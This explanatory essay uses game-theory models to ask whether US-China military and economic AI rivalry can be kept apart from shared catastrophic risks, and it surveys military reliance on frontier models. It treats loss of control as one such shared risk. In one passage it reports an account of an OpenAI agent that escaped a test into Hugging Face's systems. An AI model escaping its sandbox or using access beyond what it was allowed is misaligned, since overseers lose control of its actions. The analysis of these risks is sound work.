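# Can rivals separate military and economic AI competition from the shared risks of frontier AI?

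## The two contests and what it would mean to separate them

The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage from artificial intelligence (AI), but both would suffer if a very capable AI system escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic. Officials sometimes treat these as separate subjects, one for rivalry and one for cooperation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did so on November 20, 2026, just after President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead and defended limits on the AI chips that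 China can buy.

Other remarks from Washington link the two subjects more closely. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump and Xi agreed in September to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). On that view, guardrails affect the competition itself because they would weaken the US position.

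Much of the difficulty comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same model might write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. If its developers have made a bad enough mistake, it might also do something that neither government wanted.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory gives a precise way to ask whether two contests are one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject as the study of how interactions between rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. For a state, it might reflect security, prosperity or survival. "Rational" means only that a player picks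 the move with the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both go to the same shop, neither wants to leave alone for the other one. The game therefore has two equilibria, one at each shop, and in each of them one friend is at the shop they like less. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and knowing the payoffs may not be enough to predict which one the players will reach.

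Writing about AI rivalry often draws on two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (here, by racing ahead) whatever the other does, so a mutual race is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and prefers to race only if it expects a race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria, and doubt about each other keeps the players from mutual restraint, the better outcome.

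Researchers disagree about which game the rivals are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, because the race itself endangers whoever enters it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if certain inequalities between the payoffs hold. This conditional framing seems right, because the payoffs determine which game the rivals are in, and people disagree about the payoffs.

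Treating each country as a single player is a simplification. Private companies train most American frontier models, and cabinet members have different views. In the CNBC interview, for example, Bessent had to play down a disagreement with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions. The simplification is still useful for asking what a government would want if its officials agreed.

### The contest over relative gain

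A relative gain is one that a state measures by how far it moves ahead of its rival, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In AI, the rivals seek such gains in weapons, intelligence, markets and productivity. For example, the military priorities in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) are a reliable supply of drones, AI in command and control (the systems through which commanders direct their forces), and AI for offensive hacking. On the economic side, it stresses guaranteed access to AI chips.

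The United States and China are pursuing somewhat different goals in AI. US companies push the frontier with the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centers, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper open-source models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). One country could therefore lead in capability while the other leads in customers. Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation leading on the technology "wins", which leaves less room for a split outcome.

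*Some Simple Economics of AGI* writes this contest as a formula. A state's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ:

payoff = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Suppose one state has a capability of 10 and the other 8. If ψ is 1, their payoffs are +2 and −2. If both then advance by 5, the payoffs don't change, because only the gap counts in this pure case of relative gain. If ψ is 0.5, the payoffs start at 6 and 3, and the same joint advance raises them to 8.5 and 5.5, so both states gain.

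Real competition probably lies between these cases and varies by field. A better missile defense is valuable mostly because it shifts the balance with the other side. A more productive hospital benefits a country whatever its rival does, though a government worried about long-run power may still compare growth rates. "Military and economic competition" therefore includes some areas of nearly pure rivalry and others where both countries can gain.

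### The contest over shared catastrophe

A shared catastrophe is a harm from advanced AI that falls on both rivals, whichever of them caused it. Pure relative gain doesn't measure this harm. If a disaster takes 5 from each state in the example above, the gap stays at 2, and a government that looked only at the gap would record no loss. The analysis therefore has to include a separate payoff for the disaster.

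Roussel and colleagues call the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. They set the benefit of winning the race safely at 1 and let the public cost exceed it. If they capped the cost at 1, human extinction would count in their model as no worse than subordination to the rival, and nothing could outweigh the fear of coming second.

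Three kinds of event dominate the discussion:

- Loss of control, in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does.
- A runaway cyber incident, in which AI-driven attacks spread beyond what anyone intended.
- A biological incident, in which AI helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers all of these subjects. It classes cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. It also includes systemic risks, such as disruption to labor markets, but most of these are not shared catastrophes in the sense used here. If AI puts American accountants out of work, China does not suffer the same loss and might conceivably benefit.

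*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the evidence for these dangers is uneven. It cites a recent expert consensus that frontier systems are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse as they improve at tasks such as pathogen design. Catastrophic loss of control has not happened, but smaller failures have. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes how a small failure could become a large disaster. One country's AI system issues a false warning or takes an unintended action in cyberspace,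 the other government reads it as an attack, and the two sides escalate before anyone finds the fault.

A harm is shared if both countries would have given something up to avoid it, even if it affects them unequally. A pandemic could therefore be a shared harm even if it hit one country much harder and so shifted the balance between them.

### Three meanings of "separate"

People who say that the rivals can separate these contests may mean that the payoffs are distinct, that the choices are independent, or that agreements are durable. Any of these can be true without the others, and people often talk past each other because they conflate them.

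Payoffs are distinct if a government can say how much it fears losing ground to its rival and how much it fears a disaster for everyone. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that does not keep the two apart. Suppose that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end either in loss of control or in decisive Chinese military advantage. A government that rates those two endings as equally bad will choose to build, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% risk.

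Suppose the government counts loss of control as three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and gives a Chinese project the same 10% chance of going wrong. Building then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 3, or 0.30. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.24, so the government waits. (Both sums leave out whatever the United States would gain by winning.) The probabilities that Katzke and Futerman assumed are unchanged. The only difference is that defeat and extinction no longer count as equally bad.

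Choices are independent if a state can decide what to do in one contest without settling or altering its best move in the other. Game theorists would call two such contests separable games. A tied choice is a single decision that settles a state's move in both games. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a model in which the payoffs are perfectly distinct but the choice is tied. Each of two players chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from a full pause to top speed. A player's income rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the more capable system exceeds what safety research can handle, both players face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their income. The leader's choice of speed therefore affects both its competitive position and the shared danger.

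In the model, danger depends only on the more capable system. The leader therefore adds risk when it extends its lead, but a player that is behind can catch up without adding any until it draws level. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Independence can also hold when the payoffs can't be divided between the two contests. A government that hardens its electricity grid against AI-driven attacks protects it from both the rival's military hackers and a runaway AI agent. Nobody could say how to split the benefit, but the work is worth doing whether the country's laboratories race or pause.

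Agreements are durable if the rivals keep cooperating on the shared danger while they fight about other things, a practice diplomats call compartmentalization. This can work even when the cooperation and the competition rely on the same technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Space Station as a case of rivals pooling resources. The United States and Russia kept running the station together after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even though rocketry serves missiles as well as spacecraft. Nobody first had to work out how much of the station's value was science and how much was prestige.

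Independent technology does not guarantee that cooperation will last. Even if both sides could manage the cooperation technically, a dispute about something else may stop it. Xiao thinks the obstacles to cooperating against terrorist and criminal misuse of AI are more political than technical, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

As a claim about independent choices, Bessent's remark is mostly right. The United States can keep a human in charge of major military operations and still train larger models, because the rule does not limit how capable those models become. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the speed of AI-assisted operations could reduce human approval to a reflexive click. A country that insists on real deliberation might then give up some speed in battle, which is a competitive disadvantage. Bessent's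 further statement that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement is a claim about durability, and he made it a day after the presidents met.

### The rival answers

One view is that rivals can keep the contests apart. Katzke and Futerman hold that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Another view is that AI's dual use, for both civilian and military purposes, ties the contests together. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes how armed forces increasingly rely on the same cloud computing, general-purpose models and researchers as everyone else. A third view is that diplomacy ties the contests together even where technology does not, because governments punishing each other over chips and trade may be unable or unwilling to sustain a safety agreement.

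## When two games between the same rivals can be played separately

Katzke and Futerman's claim that a country can pursue technological advantage without racing to superintelligence is true only under some conditions. A small example shows what they are. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real stakes, so it shows only how those stakes would combine.

Two states, A and B, play a competition game and a frontier game. In the competition game, each state either pushes for military and economic advantage or restrains itself. Pushing might mean buying drones or installing existing AI models in factories. If only one state pushes, it gains g and its rival loses g. If both push, their efforts offset each other and both get 0. Both also get 0 if neither pushes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

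| | B pushes | B restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 0, 0 | g, −g |
| **A restrains** | −g, g | 0, 0 |

In the frontier game, each state either trains a more capable frontier model ("advances") or holds. Advancing creates a risk of shared catastrophe. Each state loses 4 if one of them advances and 6 if both do. These are expected losses, so a 4% chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 100 counts as a loss of 4.

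| | B advances | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A advances** | −6, −6 | −4, −4 |
| **A holds** | −4, −4 | 0, 0 |

If a state can make these two decisions independently, both are easy because each has a dominant move, one that is better whatever the rival does. Pushing is dominant because it gives A g rather than 0 if B restrains, and 0 rather than −g if B pushes. At the frontier, holding is dominant because it gives A 0 rather than −4 if B holds, and −4 rather than −6 if B advances.

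Both states therefore push and hold, and each ends up with 0. They compete as hard as they can without any risk of catastrophe, and they need no treaty or trust to do so. The two games are fully separable, and raising g from 1 to 1,000 would not change either decision.

### One decision instead of two

Now suppose a state can push only by advancing at the frontier, perhaps because every weapon and product that matters runs on the newest models. It then faces a tied choice between "go" (push and advance) and "stop" (restrain and hold). Adding the two tables cell by cell gives the payoffs.

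| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −6, −6 | g − 4, −g − 4 |
| **A stops** | −g − 4, g − 4 | 0, 0 |

The result now depends on g.

| g | Payoffs if A goes alone | A's best reply if B stops | A's best reply if B goes | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −5 | Stop | Stop | Stopping is dominant |
| 3 | −1, −7 | Stop | Go | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 1, −9 | Go | Go | Prisoner's dilemma |

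The trust dilemma is also called the "stag hunt," after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts.

If the rival stops, a state gets g − 4 by going and 0 by stopping, so going is better when g is above 4. If the rival goes, the state gets −6 by going and −g − 4 by stopping, so going is better when g is above 2. The first threshold is 4 because a single advance does that much harm to the state making it. The second is 2 because a second advance adds that much harm, which is all a state can prevent by stopping when its rival goes.

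When g is between 2 and 4, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, A does better by stopping when p is above (g − 2)/2. At g = 3, A needs to be more than 50% confident that B will stop, and at g = 3.8, more than 90%. Each state needs more trust as the competitive stakes rise, and above 4 even complete trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival would stop would still go.

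*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In the worked example, a single race changes from one game to the other when g rises above 4.

At g = 5, tying the two decisions together leaves each state 6 worse off, at −6 instead of the 0 it would get by deciding separately. At g = 3, each state loses 6 if the two fail to trust each other and nothing if they succeed.

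The harm figures matter as much as g does. Suppose a second advance were more dangerous than the first, so that each state lost 10 if both advanced. With g = 5, each state would advance if its rival stopped (1 beats 0) and stop if its rival advanced (−9 beats −10). This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

Suppose instead that a second advance added no harm, so both states lost 4 whether one or both of them advanced. A state whose rival was already racing would then race for any advantage at all, even if the loss were 4,000. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result for artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Each player in Tan's model decides when to deploy such a system. The catastrophe would do both players the same harm whoever deployed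 first, so that harm does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that a larger danger does not deter a race that has already begun.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2025 model that Tan summarises, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race starts, whereas in Tan's model the opponent is already accelerating. Both results are possible in the worked example. With a loss of 4 from any advance and g = 3, each side does best to stop if its rival stops and to go if its rival goes.

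The harm cancels completely only if a state's own restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. If a second racer adds to the risk, or if the leader would slow down without a competitor, part of the harm does not cancel. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which amounts to assuming a very large g.

### How much of the competition rides on the frontier

The choices in the two games can be completely independent, completely tied, or somewhere in between. A country that trains a better frontier model may gain in cyber operations and software but not in shipbuilding. The spillover share, s, is the fraction of the military and economic stakes that depends on who advances at the frontier. Only s × g of the stakes then depends on the frontier choice. The states contest the remaining (1 − s) × g through a separate decision to push or restrain, in which pushing is still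 the dominant strategy.

The thresholds for the frontier choice now apply to s × g. Going alone pays when s × g is above 4, and joining a race pays when it is above 2. Take g = 10:

| Spillover share | Stakes riding on the frontier | Game at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Below 2 | Holding is dominant |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 to 4 | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.4 | Above 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the cases of g = 1, 3 and 5 from the fully tied game, so separation is a matter of degree. At a share of 0.1 the two contests overlap and a state gains something by advancing alone, but too little to change any state's decision. Each state therefore behaves at the frontier as it would if there were no competition. The contests are inseparable only if the overlap is large enough to outweigh the danger, and showing that AI is dual use, or that better models help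 armies, does not establish that.

The cut-offs vary with the total stakes, g, because the thresholds are 2/g and 4/g. If the total stakes double to 20, a prisoner's dilemma begins at a share of 0.2. If the stakes are 4 or less, it never begins, even when every weapon and product depends on the frontier. Doubling both harm figures doubles the thresholds. Two analysts who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether the games are separable because one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects a modest commercial lead. The actual share depends on which weapons and industries need the newest models.

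Governments could also reduce what a state gains by advancing alone. Tan shows that if the winner has to share enough of the prize, the pressure to deploy dangerous systems early disappears. Suppose the choice is fully tied and g = 5. If a state that advanced alone had to give its rival a fifth of its gain, the effective stake would fall to 4, the edge of the prisoner's dilemma. If it had to give up more than three-fifths, stopping would become the dominant strategy. Making the winner share would be difficult because it would by then be the stronger party.

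### Payoffs that split and choices that do not

The tied game came from adding a competition game to a frontier game, so it is no surprise that it can be taken apart again. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the same can be done with every two-player game whose payoffs are in a common unit such as money. Each game is the sum of a common-interest part, in which the players always receive the same amount, and a zero-sum part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For any pair of payoffs (a, b):

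common-interest part = (a + b)/2 for each player

zero-sum part = (a − b)/2 for the first player and the negative of that for the second

The formula recovers both original games from the combined payoffs. When A goes alone at g = 3, the payoffs are (−1, −7). Half the sum is −4 and half the difference is 3, so A gets −4 + 3 and B gets −4 − 3. The −4 is the frontier game's loss from one advance, and the 3 is the competition game's stake. When both go, the payoffs (−6, −6) split into −6 each from the frontier game and 0 from the zero-sum competition game.

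A government can therefore describe its shared interest and its rivalry separately, however entangled the technology is, but that does not let it act on them separately. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the difference with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor places a cart at either an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1.

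| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does best at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $400 in total. They would earn $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport. In the common-interest part of the game, the best outcome is for the second vendor to go to the airport, which gives each vendor $340. In the zero-sum part, the second vendor does best at the beach, losing $100 instead of $260. Although the payoffs can be divided into these two parts, the second vendor has only one cart and must choose a single location for both.

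Kalai and Kalai propose a solution for players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. It adds the best result of the common-interest part, $340 each, to the result of good play in the zero-sum part, $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The first vendor should therefore end up with $440 and the second with $240. To reach these totals, the second vendor goes to the airport and the first pays the second $160.

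For the tied AI game at g = 5, the same method prescribes that both states stop. Neither pays the other, and each receives 0, as it would have from independent choices. A binding agreement could therefore replace separation, but no court can enforce one between the United States and China. The method also assumes that players care only about average payoffs, and a government may not treat a 1% chance of extinction as one-hundredth as bad as certain extinction.

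The split also depends on the units used to measure each rival's payoffs. Doubling B's payoffs changes (−1, −7) to (−1, −14) and the common-interest part from −4 to −7.5. No decision changes, because B still ranks its options in the same order. Statements such as "60% of this relationship is shared interest" therefore mean little unless both rivals' losses can be measured on the same scale.

### Caring about the gap

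So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Many theorists of international relations doubt that states behave this way. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that because no world government protects states from one another, a state has to worry that a partner will turn a larger gain into a threat. His formula for a state's utility is:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's payoff, W is its rival's, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. The formula expresses the same idea as the rivalry coefficient ψ in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Dividing it by 1 + k gives V − ψW, where ψ = k/(1 + k), so when k is 1, ψ is 0.5.

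If a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −6, then W − V is 0, so U is −6 for any value of k. Every outcome in the frontier game hurts both states equally, so concern for relative position leaves the payoffs unchanged and holding remains dominant. In the competition game, a lone pusher's utility is g − k(−g − g), or (1 + 2k)g. A larger k makes pushing more attractive, but pushing was already dominant. So when the two choices are independent, even bitter rivals push in the competition game and hold in the frontier game.

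When the choice is fully tied, k makes restraint harder because it raises the effective stake from g to (1 + 2k)g. At g = 1, stopping is dominant for states that care only about their own payoffs (k = 0). If k is 1, the effective stake is 3 and the states are in a stag hunt. If k is 2, it is 5 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivalry can therefore undermine restraint without changing how much either state values avoiding the disaster.

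Restraint can also fail when one state loses more from it than the other. Suppose the leading state loses 3 by holding back, because it gives up its lead, and the lagging state loses 1. Both lose less than they would in a race, where each loses 6. But the leader loses 2 more than its rival, so its utility is −3 − 2k, and when k is above 1.5 it would rather race than accept a deal that lets its rival catch up. A payment of 1 from the laggard to the leader would leave both at −2, and the leader would then prefer the deal for any k.

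In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found two faults in Grieco's account. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if its partner gains more, but his formula allows some of these deals. If a state expects 25 from a deal, its partner expects 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. This is positive, so the state accepts.

Grieco also neglected what happens without a deal. Lieshout points out that a state may resent an ally's larger gain and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. The leading state above is in a similar position when k is 1. Holding gives it a utility of −5, which is worse than 0 but better than the −6 it would get from a race, its actual alternative.

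*Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a 1996 literature review by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, lists conditions that Grieco and others thought would raise or lower k. They expected states to care more about gaps as their relationship comes closer to war, when their own power is declining, and when gains convert easily into military strength or bargaining power. They expected states to care less when they face a common adversary or when one is so much stronger that no deal could alter the ranking. Most of these conditions suggest a high k between the United States and China, two closely matched powers competing over a military technology.

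Grieco's main evidence came from agreements on non-tariff trade barriers that governments negotiated in the 1970s. He expected relative gains to matter little there because most of the countries were military allies. Yet according to Hasenclever and colleagues, he found that the agreements on government purchasing and technical standards did badly because European governments feared losing ground to the United States and Japan in critical technologies. Europe would have gained from both agreements in absolute terms. If allies behaved like that over technical standards, rivals may well do so over AI. But this is a single case, and Grieco inferred the relative-gains motive from comparing a handful of agreements.

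### When relative gains block cooperation

Three political scientists answered that a concern for relative gains blocks cooperation only under particular conditions. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the concern impedes cooperation between two states. But it matters much less if the game, judged by absolute gains alone, was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when more than two states compete.

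The frontier game on its own supports Snidal's result, since each state prefers to hold even if its rival advances. The tied game at g = 1 is a reason not to rely too heavily on that result. Like the frontier game, it isn't a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms, but it becomes one when k = 2.

The number of rivals can change whether a deal is worth making. Suppose that a deal gives A 2 and B 3. If B is A's only rival and k is 2, A's utility is 2 − 2 × (3 − 2), or 0, so the deal is worthless to A. Suppose instead that A has two more rivals, who are outside the deal and get nothing, and that A compares itself with the average of all three, which is 1. A loses ground to B but gains on the other two, and its utility is 2 − 2 × (1 − 2), or 4. This probably helps little with AI, because computing power and talent are so concentrated in the United States and China that Roussel and colleagues think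 a two-player model is justified.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) objected to treating k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, as a fixed trait. In his model, states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face. According to an essay on E-IR, an international relations website, cooperation is unlikely when states expect to lose little by fighting, but becomes feasible when the expected losses are large enough to deter war. A rival that can't benefit from attacking can't do much with its relative gain.

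Powell's argument suggests that ordinary shifts in AI capability should matter less between two nuclear powers than the rhetoric implies. The exception would be an advance that let one side attack without suffering much in return, for example by disabling the other's nuclear forces. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that draws on Powell's work, similarly argues that if one player in a repeated game can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round in which to retaliate. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent dominance believe that AI could make this possible, so a high k is a reasonable response for them.

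Morrow (1997) noted in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* that a state can respond to a stronger rival by arming. Suppose that trade brings A 10 and B 15, and B spends 4 of its gain on weapons. If A can match them by spending 4, it keeps 6 and is still better off than without trade. Relative gains would block the trade only if A had to spend its entire gain on defense. That would require a very unequal division of the benefits, or rivals that put a large fraction of their gains into arms.

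Morrow's reasoning applies to much of the AI competition. A country worried that its rival will profit more from medical or industrial AI can trade anyway and spend part of its gains on defense. This approach works less well if matching the rival means training a more dangerous frontier model, because both countries then bear the added risk. It fails if the rival's lead becomes decisive before the country can respond.

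Grieco did not concede in his exchange with Powell and Snidal (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and he found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell defended the value of alternative assumptions, and Snidal supplied a further proof of his main result. Whoever is right, holding is dominant in the AI case at any value of k if choices are independent and losses from disaster are equal.

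### Uncertainty, disagreement and other players

The example gives both states the same correct numbers, but real governments have to estimate them and may disagree. Suppose that the choice is fully tied and g is 3. State A believes the harm figures of 4 and 6, while State B believes they are half as large, at 2 and 3. B expects 3 − 2, or 1, from going alone, which is better than the 0 it expects if both stop. If A goes, B expects −3 from going and −5 from stopping. B therefore goes whatever A does. A would have stopped if B had, but now it goes too, so one skeptical government is enough to start the race. Evidence that changed B's estimate of the danger might help. Assurances about intentions would not help much, because A already judges B's intentions correctly.

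Uncertainty about whether a technology will work can favor restraint. Roussel and colleagues model a leading state and a lagging one, and assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Racing is most attractive when the two states are nearly level, and it becomes more attractive when both are confident that superintelligence is achievable. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

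Roussel and colleagues' model also has an outcome they call "subversion", which cannot occur between identical players. The leader pauses because it is likely to win and fears catastrophe, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A leader that considers only its own incentives could easily miss this possibility.

A state may also be unsure what it would gain by breaking an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values continued cooperation at 1 and catastrophe at 0, and examines the first defector's chance of winning the resulting race. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the defector has a 50% chance of winning a race that ends safely, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than cooperation is worth, so the state keeps the agreement. If that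 chance is 60%, defecting is worth 1.08, so the state breaks it. Rapid detection keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50%.

The example also simplifies by using a single decision, whereas developers advance the frontier in many steps. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a race in which the unsafe move is dominant in every round. Two players who always choose it get 2 each per round, while two who always play safe get 1 each. Leaving risk aside, the expected payoff over the whole race is 68 for each unsafe player and 59 for each safe one. But risk accumulates, and the safe pair does better once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Players who judged each round separately would never see a reason to play safe. Repetition can also help cooperation by letting players punish a defection later.

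"Stop" also covers many agreements that would burden each side differently. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states generally have to bargain over which deal to adopt before they face the problem of enforcing it. A two-by-two table represents only the enforcement problem. Two governments could both prefer every version of a halt over racing and still fail to agree on one.

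A third state can turn the stag hunt between A and B into a prisoner's dilemma, even if nothing about their own rivalry changes. Suppose that C advances whatever A and B do, and that each additional advance adds 2 to everyone's losses. A and B then each lose 4 if they both stop and 8 if they both go. If we leave aside their competition with C and keep g at 3, A gets 3 − 6, or −3, by going alone, which beats the −4 it gets if both stop. If B goes, A gets −8 by going and −9 by stopping. A therefore does better by going whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

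Zagare likewise finds in *Multilateral Arms Races* that adding even one state to an arms race makes it much harder to stop. He also identifies conditions under which all the racing states could rationally pause. The most important is that some subset of them would gain by acting together. A and B meet that condition here, because each would lose 4 instead of 8 if they stopped together, even while C kept racing.

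## How much military and economic advantage depends on the most capable models

No government publishes what its armed forces or economy would lose by using last year's AI models, so nobody can directly measure how much they depend on the most capable ones. What armies and companies buy and run gives a rough idea, and the dependence varies widely between uses.

A use of AI counts toward the share of advantage that depends on the most capable models only if it would gain from the next frontier model. Relying on today's best models is not enough, because a country that stops advancing keeps the models it already has. An army might gain more from connecting those models to its data and teaching people to use them than from a better model, in which case it depends little on the frontier, even if its current software is advanced.

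### Drones, targeting and logistics

An attack drone usually runs its AI on a small onboard chip, because jamming can cut its link to a larger computer. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets for this purpose. By her account, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Wartime figures are hard to check, but even half that gain would be large, and it came from models far less capable than those at the frontier.

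Better frontier models could still help engineers design drones or coordinate large numbers of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists next-generation drones among the weapons that advanced AI might make possible.

Work on AI targeting also began several years before language models could do useful staff work. In 2017, the US military started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage with computer vision. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. Combining so many systems is mostly a software and management job.

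Qi Haotian gives a similar Chinese account in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi writes that China and the U.S. have already built AI widely into their weapons and support systems. Qi sees the benefits at this level as speed and precision, and thinks their scope is still fairly limited.

Logistics planners had forecasting and scheduling software long before frontier models, and their main problem now may be access. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one US official's estimate that work taking four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, where staff could not build agents, connect other software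 or use the portal inside their email. This is one person's estimate and concerns office work in general, but a better model behind the same portal would not remove those limits.

### Intelligence analysis and command support

Analysts who read reports and messages in many languages have more use for a general-purpose model, and the Pentagon buys such models from the companies that sell them to everyone else. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

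Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the US plan for joint command and control as three steps: sense, make sense and act. AI's role is mainly in the second step, where it organizes incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. They also cite a 2025 recommendation from the US Government Accountability Office that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the plan and measure progress. The Pentagon still needs a way to measure its progress, so the quality of its models is probably not what is holding it back.

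The US military also gets its models late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the product's arrival on GenAI.mil to August 31. If approval takes months, a frontier model's lead of a few months may be gone before most soldiers can use the model.

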